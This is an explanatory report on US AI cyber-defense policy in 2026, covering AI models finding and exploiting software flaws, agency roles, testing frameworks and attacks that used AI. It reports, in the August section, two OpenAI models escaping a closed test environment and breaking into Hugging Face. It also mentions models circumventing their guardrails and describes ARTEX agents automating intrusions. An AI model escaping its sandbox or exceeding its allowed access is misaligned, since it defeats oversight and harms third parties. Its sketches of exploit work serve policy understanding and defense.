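# The US administration's plans for AI cyber defense in 2026

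## How AI is used to attack and defend networks, and which US agencies are responsible

During 2026 the US administration considered, announced or started measures to defend American computer networks with artificial intelligence (AI) and against attackers who use it. They include voluntary government testing of new AI models, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, free help for water utilities and hospitals, and AI tools for the government's own systems. Most of these measures stem from a technical change that spring, when the most capable general AI models, which the industry calls frontier models, became better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

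### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to break into a system or disrupt it, and a patch is the software change that removes the vulnerability. A flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, is a convenient example because the people who found it have described how they did it.

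In early 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model they had not released, to find a 17-year-old mistake in the network file-sharing service of the operating system FreeBSD. Part of the service copied up to 400 bytes of incoming data into a space that held only 96. The excess overwrote neighboring memory, so an attacker anywhere on the internet could take complete control of the machine with a carefully built message and no password. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding such mistakes. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model in a single paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model then worked as an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction.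 The agent reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, runs the program to test the guess and writes a report. To save effort, the researchers first had the model rank the files by how likely each was to contain something interesting, and started with the highest-ranked.

Finding flaws this way is cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an outsider crash the machine remotely. An attacker with the same model and code could run the same search, so the advantage at this step goes to whoever searches first.

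After finding a vulnerability, an attacker still has to write an exploit, the code that uses it to break in. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes but had room for only 200, so Mythos split it across six messages. The whole job took several hours, with no human help after the first request. Outside researchers had also built an exploit for this vulnerability with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, but they had to guide it. In a larger comparison using vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos did so 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's outer protections. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Attackers probably gain most from AI's ability to write exploits, because that skill used to be rare. Exploit attempts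 can also help defenders. A reader of the FreeBSD code could easily have assumed that a standard protection blocked the attack, and only the attempt showed that it did not apply.

Repairing software takes longer than finding its vulnerabilities. It starts with triage, which means checking reported vulnerabilities, removing duplicates and ranking the rest by urgency. AI models can do a first round of triage and draft a patch, but people still confirm the results, and the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for the open-source projects it scans. By November 2, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight of those reported. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down as early as May, according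 to an update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program through which the company shares Mythos with defenders.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders have criticized them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), published by the security firm VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. It also found 421 patches listed on Anthropic's dashboard but 202 in its detailed ledger. Neither criticism makes the repair problem look smaller, and maintainers still have to spend time on reports with inflated ratings.

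A patch protects nobody until users install it. Publishing it also shows attackers where the mistake was, and they can try to exploit it before users install the patch. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos on 100 publicly known vulnerabilities in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers. Mythos selected 40 as promising and produced working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks for each. AI helps defenders less with installing patches. It can spot misconfigured systems and sort alarms, but it cannot decide when a hospital may restart its servers to install a patch.

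### Why the defender has more to do

An attacker needs only one way into a network, while a defender has to close every one that matters. Defenders must test each patch in case it breaks something, then install it on every affected machine without stopping a service that people depend on. This is hardest in critical infrastructure, the systems such as water, power, hospitals and banks whose failure would seriously harm the country. Many of the companies and public bodies that run these systems use old control equipment that needs custom repairs, and they often lack money and technical staff, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The workload is also growing. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, contained over five times as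 many patches as usual.

An attacker who needs only one way in may still have to exploit several flaws, because modern systems have layers of protection. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Anthropic's researchers had not turned any of its remotely reachable vulnerabilities into a working attack. The Linux exploits that succeeded started from an ordinary account on the machine, and nearly a dozen of them chained two, three or four vulnerabilities. Layers that only make an attack tedious will probably be less effective from now on, because fatigue does not limit a model.

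Attackers were already exploiting vulnerabilities quickly before Mythos. *M-Trends 2026* reports that 32% of the break-ins Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, and that on average attackers were using a vulnerability seven days before its patch came out (Kutscher, 2026). Verizon (2026) found a similar share, 31%, and exploits overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of its annual survey. Both data sets predate Mythos, and Kutscher did not consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI, attributing the vast majority to ordinary human and systemic failures.

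Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until it crashes. Security specialists once feared that fuzzing would mainly help attackers, but it is now a routine part of defense. Anthropic sells these AI tools, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat, but some evidence supports it. Companies that used a publicly available Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were far faster than the open-source projects, largely because they did not have to wait for outside volunteers. CSIS is more cautious, saying that the strongest results for AI in defense still come from pilots and controlled settings, and that attackers could outpace defenders while the new tools spread.

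### Which agencies do what

No single US agency is responsible for securing the whole government, let alone private industry, and cyber rules differ across the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), led by Sean Cairncross, is the White House office for cyber policy. It coordinates other agencies' work and consults industry. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber defense agency. It helps operators and handles their incident reports, but it relies mostly on persuasion. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* describes CISA as having been "gutted" early in President Trump's second term.

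The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects the most sensitive government networks. The Pentagon defends military networks and, through its Cyber Command, attacks foreign ones. The command first had dedicated funding for AI in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new models for national security risks under agreements with developers including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

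The president's June order on AI security put the Treasury in charge of the new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, an unexpected role for a department that ordinarily deals with the financial system. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken up the threat to banks early. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* objects that much of the government's cyber expertise sits in ONCD and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, which have only a consulting role in the clearinghouse. Officials told Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, that Bessent thought Cairncross was responding too slowly to Mythos and that the two disagreed over who should do what.

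### The cyber strategy of March 2026

The administration already had a general plan when Mythos appeared. On March 6, 2026, it published the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), four pages and a cover letter, with six priorities:

1. Shape adversary behavior: use offensive and defensive operations against hostile states and criminals, and give companies incentives to disrupt their networks.
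2. Promote common sense regulation: simplify cyber rules and lower the cost of complying with them.
3. Modernize and secure federal networks: replace outdated technology and adopt AI-powered defenses.
4. Secure critical infrastructure: harden power, finance, telecommunications, data centers, water and hospitals, and move away from suppliers in adversary countries.
5. Sustain superiority in critical and emerging technologies: protect American AI models and data centers, and adopt AI agents for network defense.
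6. Build talent and capacity: train and recruit more cyber specialists.

AI for defense was thus official policy a month before Anthropic's announcement. In February, ONCD's Alexandra Seymour had warned that companies and agencies that deploy AI to protect themselves might give attackers more targets, according to CyberScoop's *ONCD official says Trump administration aims to bolster AI use for defense* (2026).

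The strategy contains few steps for reaching its goals. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) that each of the six priorities mirrors earlier government policy, and that the action plan Cairncross had promised did not appear to have been released with the strategy. CSIS liked the aggressive tone but called the document more a statement of goals than a strategy, because it does not match resources to those goals. The most disputed passage concerns companies disrupting adversary networks. Private "hacking back" is currently illegal, and the White House did not explain who would vet the companies or choose the targets.

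### Mythos and the hands-off policy

Until at least March 2026, the administration wanted as few rules on AI as possible, so that American companies would stay ahead of China's. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI, which required developers to evaluate their models for safety and report on those with possible military uses. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation that aimed to give companies largely free rein (GZERO Media, 2026).

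On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their systems before similar models spread. Mythos's hacking ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning rather than specific training, so competitors' models would probably gain it too.

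*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos's skill at building complete attacks as a main reason for withholding it. The paper cites ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd that uses 41 old vulnerabilities in the engine behind the Chrome browser. Using Mythos, Anthropic's testers exploited 21 of them to run their own code. The only other model to succeed at that level did so with two.

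Some specialists think Anthropic oversold Mythos. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), calls the launch a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic's researchers report that Mythos finds more vulnerabilities, and more severe ones, but concede that public models were already very good at finding them. Schneier's objection is about finding vulnerabilities, but the evidence for a large improvement is much stronger for exploiting them. In October, Anthropic widened access by opening later Mythos models to vetted security professionals.

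The announcement caused alarm in Washington within days. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about what the model could do to their sector. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the model's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so restraint by one company no longer offered much protection. Officials began to consider ideas they had dismissed a year earlier. ONCD discussed a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models before federal, state and local governments used them. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further and spoke of proving new models safe before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

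Mythos was one of several causes. The Pentagon framework was already being developed before the model appeared, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) also points to evidence that advanced models sometimes circumvent their guardrails, and to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

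Policy also changed less than the talk in May suggested. Trump's June 2 order made testing voluntary, and CSIS concluded that worry about Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little. That is a fair description of the formal rules, since developers still had no duty to submit their models, but in practice officials had become much more involved. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described case-by-case interventions with companies, under rules that nobody had spelled out.

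## What the administration said about AI cyber defense in August 2026

US officials made most of their August 2026 statements about AI and cyber defense in the first week of the month, at a White House meeting with AI companies and at conferences in Las Vegas. The subject had become more urgent after an accident in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between July 9 and July 13. On July 29 a reporter asked President Trump whether he was considering controls on AI. "We're looking at controls," he answered, adding that he did not want restrictions that would put the United States second to China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*).

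### What officials were considering

On August 4, officials told AI companies that they were considering extending the government's voluntary testing of new models to open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change the models. A White House official had declared the voluntary testing framework complete the day before, and it exempted such models. Mitchell (2026) reported the officials' remark on August 5 in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, citing people familiar with the meeting. The report does not name the officials or give a date, budget or responsible agency for the change.

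The exemption leaves a gap because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can block attackers' accounts or withdraw the model. A test before release is therefore the government's best chance to learn what an open-weight model can do while there is still time to act. The decision also matters to the chipmaker Nvidia, a leading US developer of open-weight models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August 4 meeting.

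The "AI Cyber Defense Program" is a California initiative, not a federal one. Governor Gavin Newsom announced it on August 10 to detect vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. In September, the White House was considering a government-led incubator that would invest in cybersecurity research and spin out startups, Claims Journal reported in *White House Weighs US Incubator for Cyber Research, Startups* (2026).

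### Cairncross's case against new rules

On the day of the White House meeting, Cairncross explained the administration's approach at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. He said that officials wanted defenders to have AI "as quickly and at scale as possible" and that regulation would get in the way. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry's growth and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was approved. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" through which industry and government share information. When a breach happened, the people in that network would adapt and look for a remedy, and the problems they met would shape the structure.

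Cairncross presented the June order as an example of this balance. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that the White House pulled the order just before its scheduled release, and that the version Trump signed lacked some parts that industry had opposed. The order's light touch therefore probably partly reflects those objections as well as Cairncross's argument about speed.

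The argument has some merit. OpenAI matched Mythos within about a month, and a rule that named particular models or skills would have become outdated quickly. The argument is weaker against simple duties of conduct, such as a requirement to report an escaped model within a day, which would not go out of date when models improve.

Cairncross also called open source "vital" for spreading American AI abroad, and said the administration wanted the rest of the world to prefer US open source. The same day, his colleagues told companies that open-weight models might come under review. A quick, voluntary test need not hinder his goal, but a developer who holds a model back for a month may worry about losing ground to a Chinese competitor that can publish freely.

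### The warnings from Las Vegas

Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, told a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas on August 5 that government and business have historically reacted after attacks happen, and that AI will probably leave no time to recover. "The next decade of policy can't be on the heels of some major incident," he said, according to Claims Journal's *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn* (2026). Shortly before he spoke, Bloomberg News had reported a wave of sophisticated attacks on Wall Street firms.

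Duffy's emphasis differed from that of Cairncross, who had described a network that adapts when a breach happens. This was partly because Cairncross was talking about rules for AI developers and Duffy about the state of the country's computer systems. Still, the administration's record fits Duffy's complaint. Most of its interest in testing models came after Mythos appeared, and Trump spoke of controls only after OpenAI's models had broken out.

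Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security responsible for cyber and infrastructure risk, said on the same panel that "there will be a multiyear phase where everyone is vulnerable", because AI is giving everyone access to vulnerabilities. He saw a path to something more normal after "a couple of years". Nobody can predict the timing of such a recovery with much confidence, but security experts outside government had for months been predicting two or three years of upheaval. Alm's reasoning is also sound as far as it goes. Flaws are found much faster than they are fixed, so the danger should last until defenders have worked through the backlog. But his forecast assumes that defenders will fix old flaws faster than new code, much of it now written by AI, adds more.

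At Black Hat, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization", which means spending limited time and staff on the vulnerabilities most likely to affect critical systems. CISA has also recommended that organizations automate this ranking wherever they can. There seems to be little alternative while maintainers are so far behind on repairs. But a ranking that scores each flaw separately may put every flaw in a chained attack near the bottom, and Mythos attacked Linux by chaining several flaws together.

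Andersen also praised Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI, as a way to handle more reports than CISA's older systems had received. A fact sheet on the clearinghouse followed on August 14.

### Secret talks and the charge of an ad hoc strategy

The testing framework that officials showed to companies on August 4 is not public. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the meeting, and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) adds Microsoft. The White House official who announced the framework's completion would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone",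 according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described the measures under discussion as secret and reported that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing.

Under Trump's order, both the test of a model's hacking skills and the threshold at which a model falls under the program are classified. The framework is a separate document about how companies and the government deal with each other. It is supposed to cover issues including confidentiality, intellectual property protection and the choice of "trusted partners" who also get early access. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the test but saw none for hiding how the program works. This distinction seems right, because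 developers who knew the exact test could tune a model to pass it, whereas knowing the rules on confidentiality and early access would not help them do so. Sam Hammond, AI policy director of the Foundation for American Innovation, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are public records.

Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that national security required it and that the document was still changing. The second explanation may be closer to the truth. Some people in the industry felt the meeting had given little guidance on how the framework would work, and a Semafor columnist concluded that the government had no evaluation system yet to conceal. Weeks later, the companies were still confused about which types of models the government would review, according to Gold's CNN report on the disputes over AI oversight, *‘It feels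 like early COVID’*.

Democratic senators made a broader complaint. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wrote before the meeting that the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach to AI" was putting the country's economic security and competitiveness at risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. A letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published on August 4 was more measured. Its signers acknowledged that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but warned that even justified interventions can do harm when standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They asked how officials decide that a model is a national security risk, which laws allow them to restrict it, and whether the administration had considered that its strategy might encourage the use of Chinese models.

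The senators could point to several recent events. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department had used an export control to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. The White House had also asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. Both companies objected, but they eventually settled the disputes with the government and released the models widely. These restrictions are also hard to reconcile with Alm's remark in Las Vegas that access to AI's capabilities should not be limited to a select few.

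Officials have also disagreed about who should do the testing. When CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced new agreements with developers in May, the White House had it delete the notice within days because it would conflict with the coming order, Gold reports. The center also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings. Some officials would rather route testing through the NSA. Others say only CAISI has suitable staff, though it has only about 30 people and less than $15 million a year. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Lutnick why the center had no permanent director.

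The administration says that several departments should share the work because AI touches many industries, and that its staff cooperate closely. Much of the evidence against this comes from unnamed sources, some of whom may have a side in the dispute. But the administration undoubtedly intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI before it had any standing system for such decisions, so "ad hoc" is a fair description of how it acted. According to Fortune, Senate Democrats also blame unclear policy for American companies' growing use of Chinese AI. This claim is weaker, because Chinese models are also cheaper, which could explain the trend on its own.

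### The companies' letter of August 27

On August 27, more than 100 companies and organizations published an open letter calling for a worldwide effort to strengthen cyber defenses. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Financial companies such as Capital One, Mastercard and Visa also signed, as did the security firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint. They argued that AI gives defenders new ways to find and repair old vulnerabilities, but that time is running out to do so before AI-enabled attacks become more common and complex. They called this period a "defenders' window".

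Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, summarizes what they asked of each group:

- Every organization should make security an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and raise its standards for the technology it buys and builds, including code that AI writes.
- Security companies and their technology partners should test defenses against the abilities of frontier models and bring AI tools within reach of critical infrastructure operators.
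- Governments should coordinate defense across borders, pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money, and impose costs on attackers.
- Frontier AI companies should provide responsible access to their models, along with funding, training and support, and keep AI systems that act on their own traceable and accountable.

Many of the signers sell what the letter recommends. OpenAI published the letter on its website and a week later started Daybreak for America, a program that gives local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks access to its models. It was also working with more than 35 technology and security services to build its models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Sam Rubin, an executive at Palo Alto Networks, told Otto that AI was bringing "a generational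 shift in cybersecurity". His colleagues, who also have security products to sell, based their concern on the company's own tests of frontier models and on attacks they had seen.

The signers' interest does not make their account of the problem wrong. They blamed unpatched software, weak authentication, excessive permissions and aging systems, all of which security specialists had complained about long before Mythos. Organizations can fix much of this without buying AI. The request for public money deserves more caution, because some of the money governments give poor utilities and hospitals for AI defense would go to the companies that signed. It would help to know how much protection each dollar spent on AI defense buys compared with ordinary measures, such as hiring another technician.

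The administration could easily accept the requests to governments in principle, because imposing consequences on attackers was already the first priority of its March strategy. None of the four requests to governments and industry required the kind of regulation that Cairncross rejected. More than 1,300 senior employees of large technology companies wanted the government to go further. They signed a different open letter asking it to create tools that would help slow AI development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI supported them.

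On August 31, ONCD and Texas officials launched a six-month program to test water utilities' cyber defenses, as Nextgov's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026) reported.

### August measures by date

| Date | Measure | Who is behind it | Status at the end of August |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Framework for voluntary testing of frontier models | White House | Announced as complete; text not public |
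| August 4 | Extension of the testing to open-weight models | Unnamed administration officials | Considered |
| August 10 | AI Cyber Defense Program | State of California | Announced |
| August 14 | Fact sheet on Gold Eagle | Federal government | Clearinghouse in operation since July 14 |
| August 27 | Open letter on AI-powered cyber defense | More than 100 companies and organizations | Announced; a private appeal |
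| August 31 | Water security program in Texas | ONCD and Texas officials | Announced as a six-month pilot |

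## Evidence that attackers are using AI

The administration justifies its measures by saying that AI is changing how attackers work. The evidence comes from tests of what models can do, from attacks in which people used AI for part of the work, and from intrusions that AI agents carried out mostly by themselves. These deserve different weight because a test can prove that an attack is possible without proving that anyone has tried it, and a real attack can do a lot of damage even if the attackers hardly used AI.

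### What models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, runs some of the most demanding public tests of hacking ability. On December 1 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its results from a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model can attack without harming anyone. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than an earlier range and no route planted by the designers, so a model has to find an unintended way through.

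OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model included for comparison, failed every time, so the network was not simply easy. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

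Someone with an ordinary OpenAI subscription could not expect to repeat this result against a real company. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. But the developer adds these safeguards to the model, so they are little guide to what it could do for someone who got around them or had a similar model without them.

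How soon attackers will have such a model depends mainly on how fast open-weight models improve, because users can remove the models' safeguards. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. If the 2025 lag still held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear in 2027. The institute cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

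Those jumps have been large. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test range that simulates an attack on a small and weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute reported that in its next round of tests, a newer version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. Less than eight months after the April result, two models were defeating a much better defended network in every attempt.

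The institute also estimates how quickly this ability grows. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the time, the researchers could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The Zero Energy results make an isolated break less likely, although they come from a different kind of test.

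Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the range's design, responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI had also found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company made its discovery separately while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They told the US government before announcing the findings publicly. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, are unaffected.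 Both now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

The official response had begun on December 2, three days before the announcement, when the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency too saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard much of online finance relies on.

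Nobody has reported an attack that uses these weaknesses, so, like the tests, they are evidence only of what AI can do. But they are harder to fix than an ordinary vulnerability, which can be patched in one program, because a weak algorithm may be used in thousands of products that each have to change. Two companies reached such results separately, which suggests that withholding the methods will delay others but not keep them from finding the methods themselves.

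### The allied warning of June

The most prominent official forecast of AI-enabled attacks came on June 22 from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The heads of the countries' cybersecurity agencies, including CISA's Nick Andersen and the NSA's David Imbordino, signed a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, on a timeline of months rather than years.

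The Five Eyes agencies forecast a change in capabilities within months, but they did not predict a particular attack or say when one would come. Press reports made the warning more specific than it was. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) said that models able to overwhelm government and business defenses were months away. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) stayed closer to the text and said that the technology was poised to supercharge hacking.

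The forecast has held up well on ability, since the Zero Energy results followed within six months. The statement also says that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively", but it gives no case or figure to support this. Intelligence agencies may have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, but without it outsiders can believe the claim only as far as they trust the agencies.

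In the statement, the agencies advise leaders to cut unnecessary external connections, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for incidents. They concede that these actions "are not new" but argue that AI has made them urgent.

### Attacks in which people used AI

The best-known rough estimate of how often criminals use AI comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which covers 602 organizations around the world (IBM, 2026). One in four malicious breaches in the study involved AI. That share was 56% higher than a year earlier, which implies a rise from about 16%. Most of these breaches used deepfake impersonation (faked voices or video) or malicious software made with AI's help.

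The figure is uncertain because companies can seldom be sure whether a person or a model wrote a piece of malware, though they can sometimes tell afterward that a voice on the phone was fake. IBM, which sponsored and analyzed the study, also sells security products. The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos, so the study doesn't measure the effect of the newest models.

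IBM also reports that AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches. Some of that difference may be due to the choice of targets rather than the use of AI, because financial companies were among the most frequent targets of AI-driven attacks, and their breaches are expensive in general, at $6.3 million on average.

#### The attacks on Wall Street

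The August attacks on financial firms show how difficult attribution can be. Point72, a hedge fund, told investors on August 5 that attackers had hit it, although it had no early sign that they had taken client information. Attackers also tried to get into Millennium, Citadel, Two Sigma and several private equity firms, according to Claims Journal's *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026). Two Sigma said that it had stopped the attempt. *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the full campaign targeted more than 200 firms. Some victims paid ransoms, but Google, which investigated the campaign, did not name them.

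The attackers used voice phishing, in which they telephoned employees, pretended to be the company's IT support and got them to give up their login details. Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), a law firm's note for financial clients, stresses that the attacks did not start with malware or a previously unknown vulnerability. Experts cited in Dunya News' *Hackers target major US financial firms with phone-based ransomware campaign* (2026) described the methods as low-tech.

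Nobody has publicly established that the attackers who targeted Point72 used AI. Claims Journal defines voice phishing as the use of technology to mimic voices, which may suggest that they did, but a caller posing as a help desk worker does not need to mimic anyone, because most employees don't know what the help desk sounds like. The comments about AI in that report come from outside specialists. One of them, Vinod Paul, whose company provides IT services to hedge funds, said that attackers could once target 50 organizations and "now they can do 1,000", but he was describing a general trend, not what happened at Point72.

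The group's history also makes it less likely that the spring's new models contributed much to the campaign. Google attributes the campaign to extortionists it tracks as UNC6671, who emerged in early 2026 and have since operated under several names, according to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026), Google's report from May, already described the same basic approach. The attackers may well have used AI to research their targets or write scripts for the calls, which would be hard to detect, but they would not have needed it.

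Claims Journal reported the attacks together with Duffy's and Alm's warnings in Las Vegas, which made the connection with AI look closer than it was. The attacks support the officials' more general point that large financial firms are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence that attackers are using AI.

### Intrusions carried out largely by AI agents

Much better evidence of AI use came on November 13, when the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned about ARTEX, a free program that automates most stages of an intrusion. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX passes the work to AI agents. The FBI calls these agents "super intelligence", but they run on ordinary commercial or freely available language models from outside suppliers. ARTEX has no AI model of its own.

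A developer using the name Autumn-27 published the program ARTEX in July and said it was meant for authorized security testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own systems. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer is Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Criminals and state hackers were using ARTEX by August. Li withdrew it on October 8 and denied responsibility for the crimes, but by then copies were widespread and a commercial version existed.

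According to the FBI, attackers in some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, which gives extensive control over a system, in less than three hours. Financially motivated attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information about some 67,000 people. Another operation went through ConnectWise, an IT management software company, to reach customers of its backup service. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for that attack.

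The scale of the ConnectWise attack is uncertain. The FBI's document says that it "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts, but the version of the same alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins to them. Those attempts may have failed, so it is safer to say only that the attackers tried to sign in.

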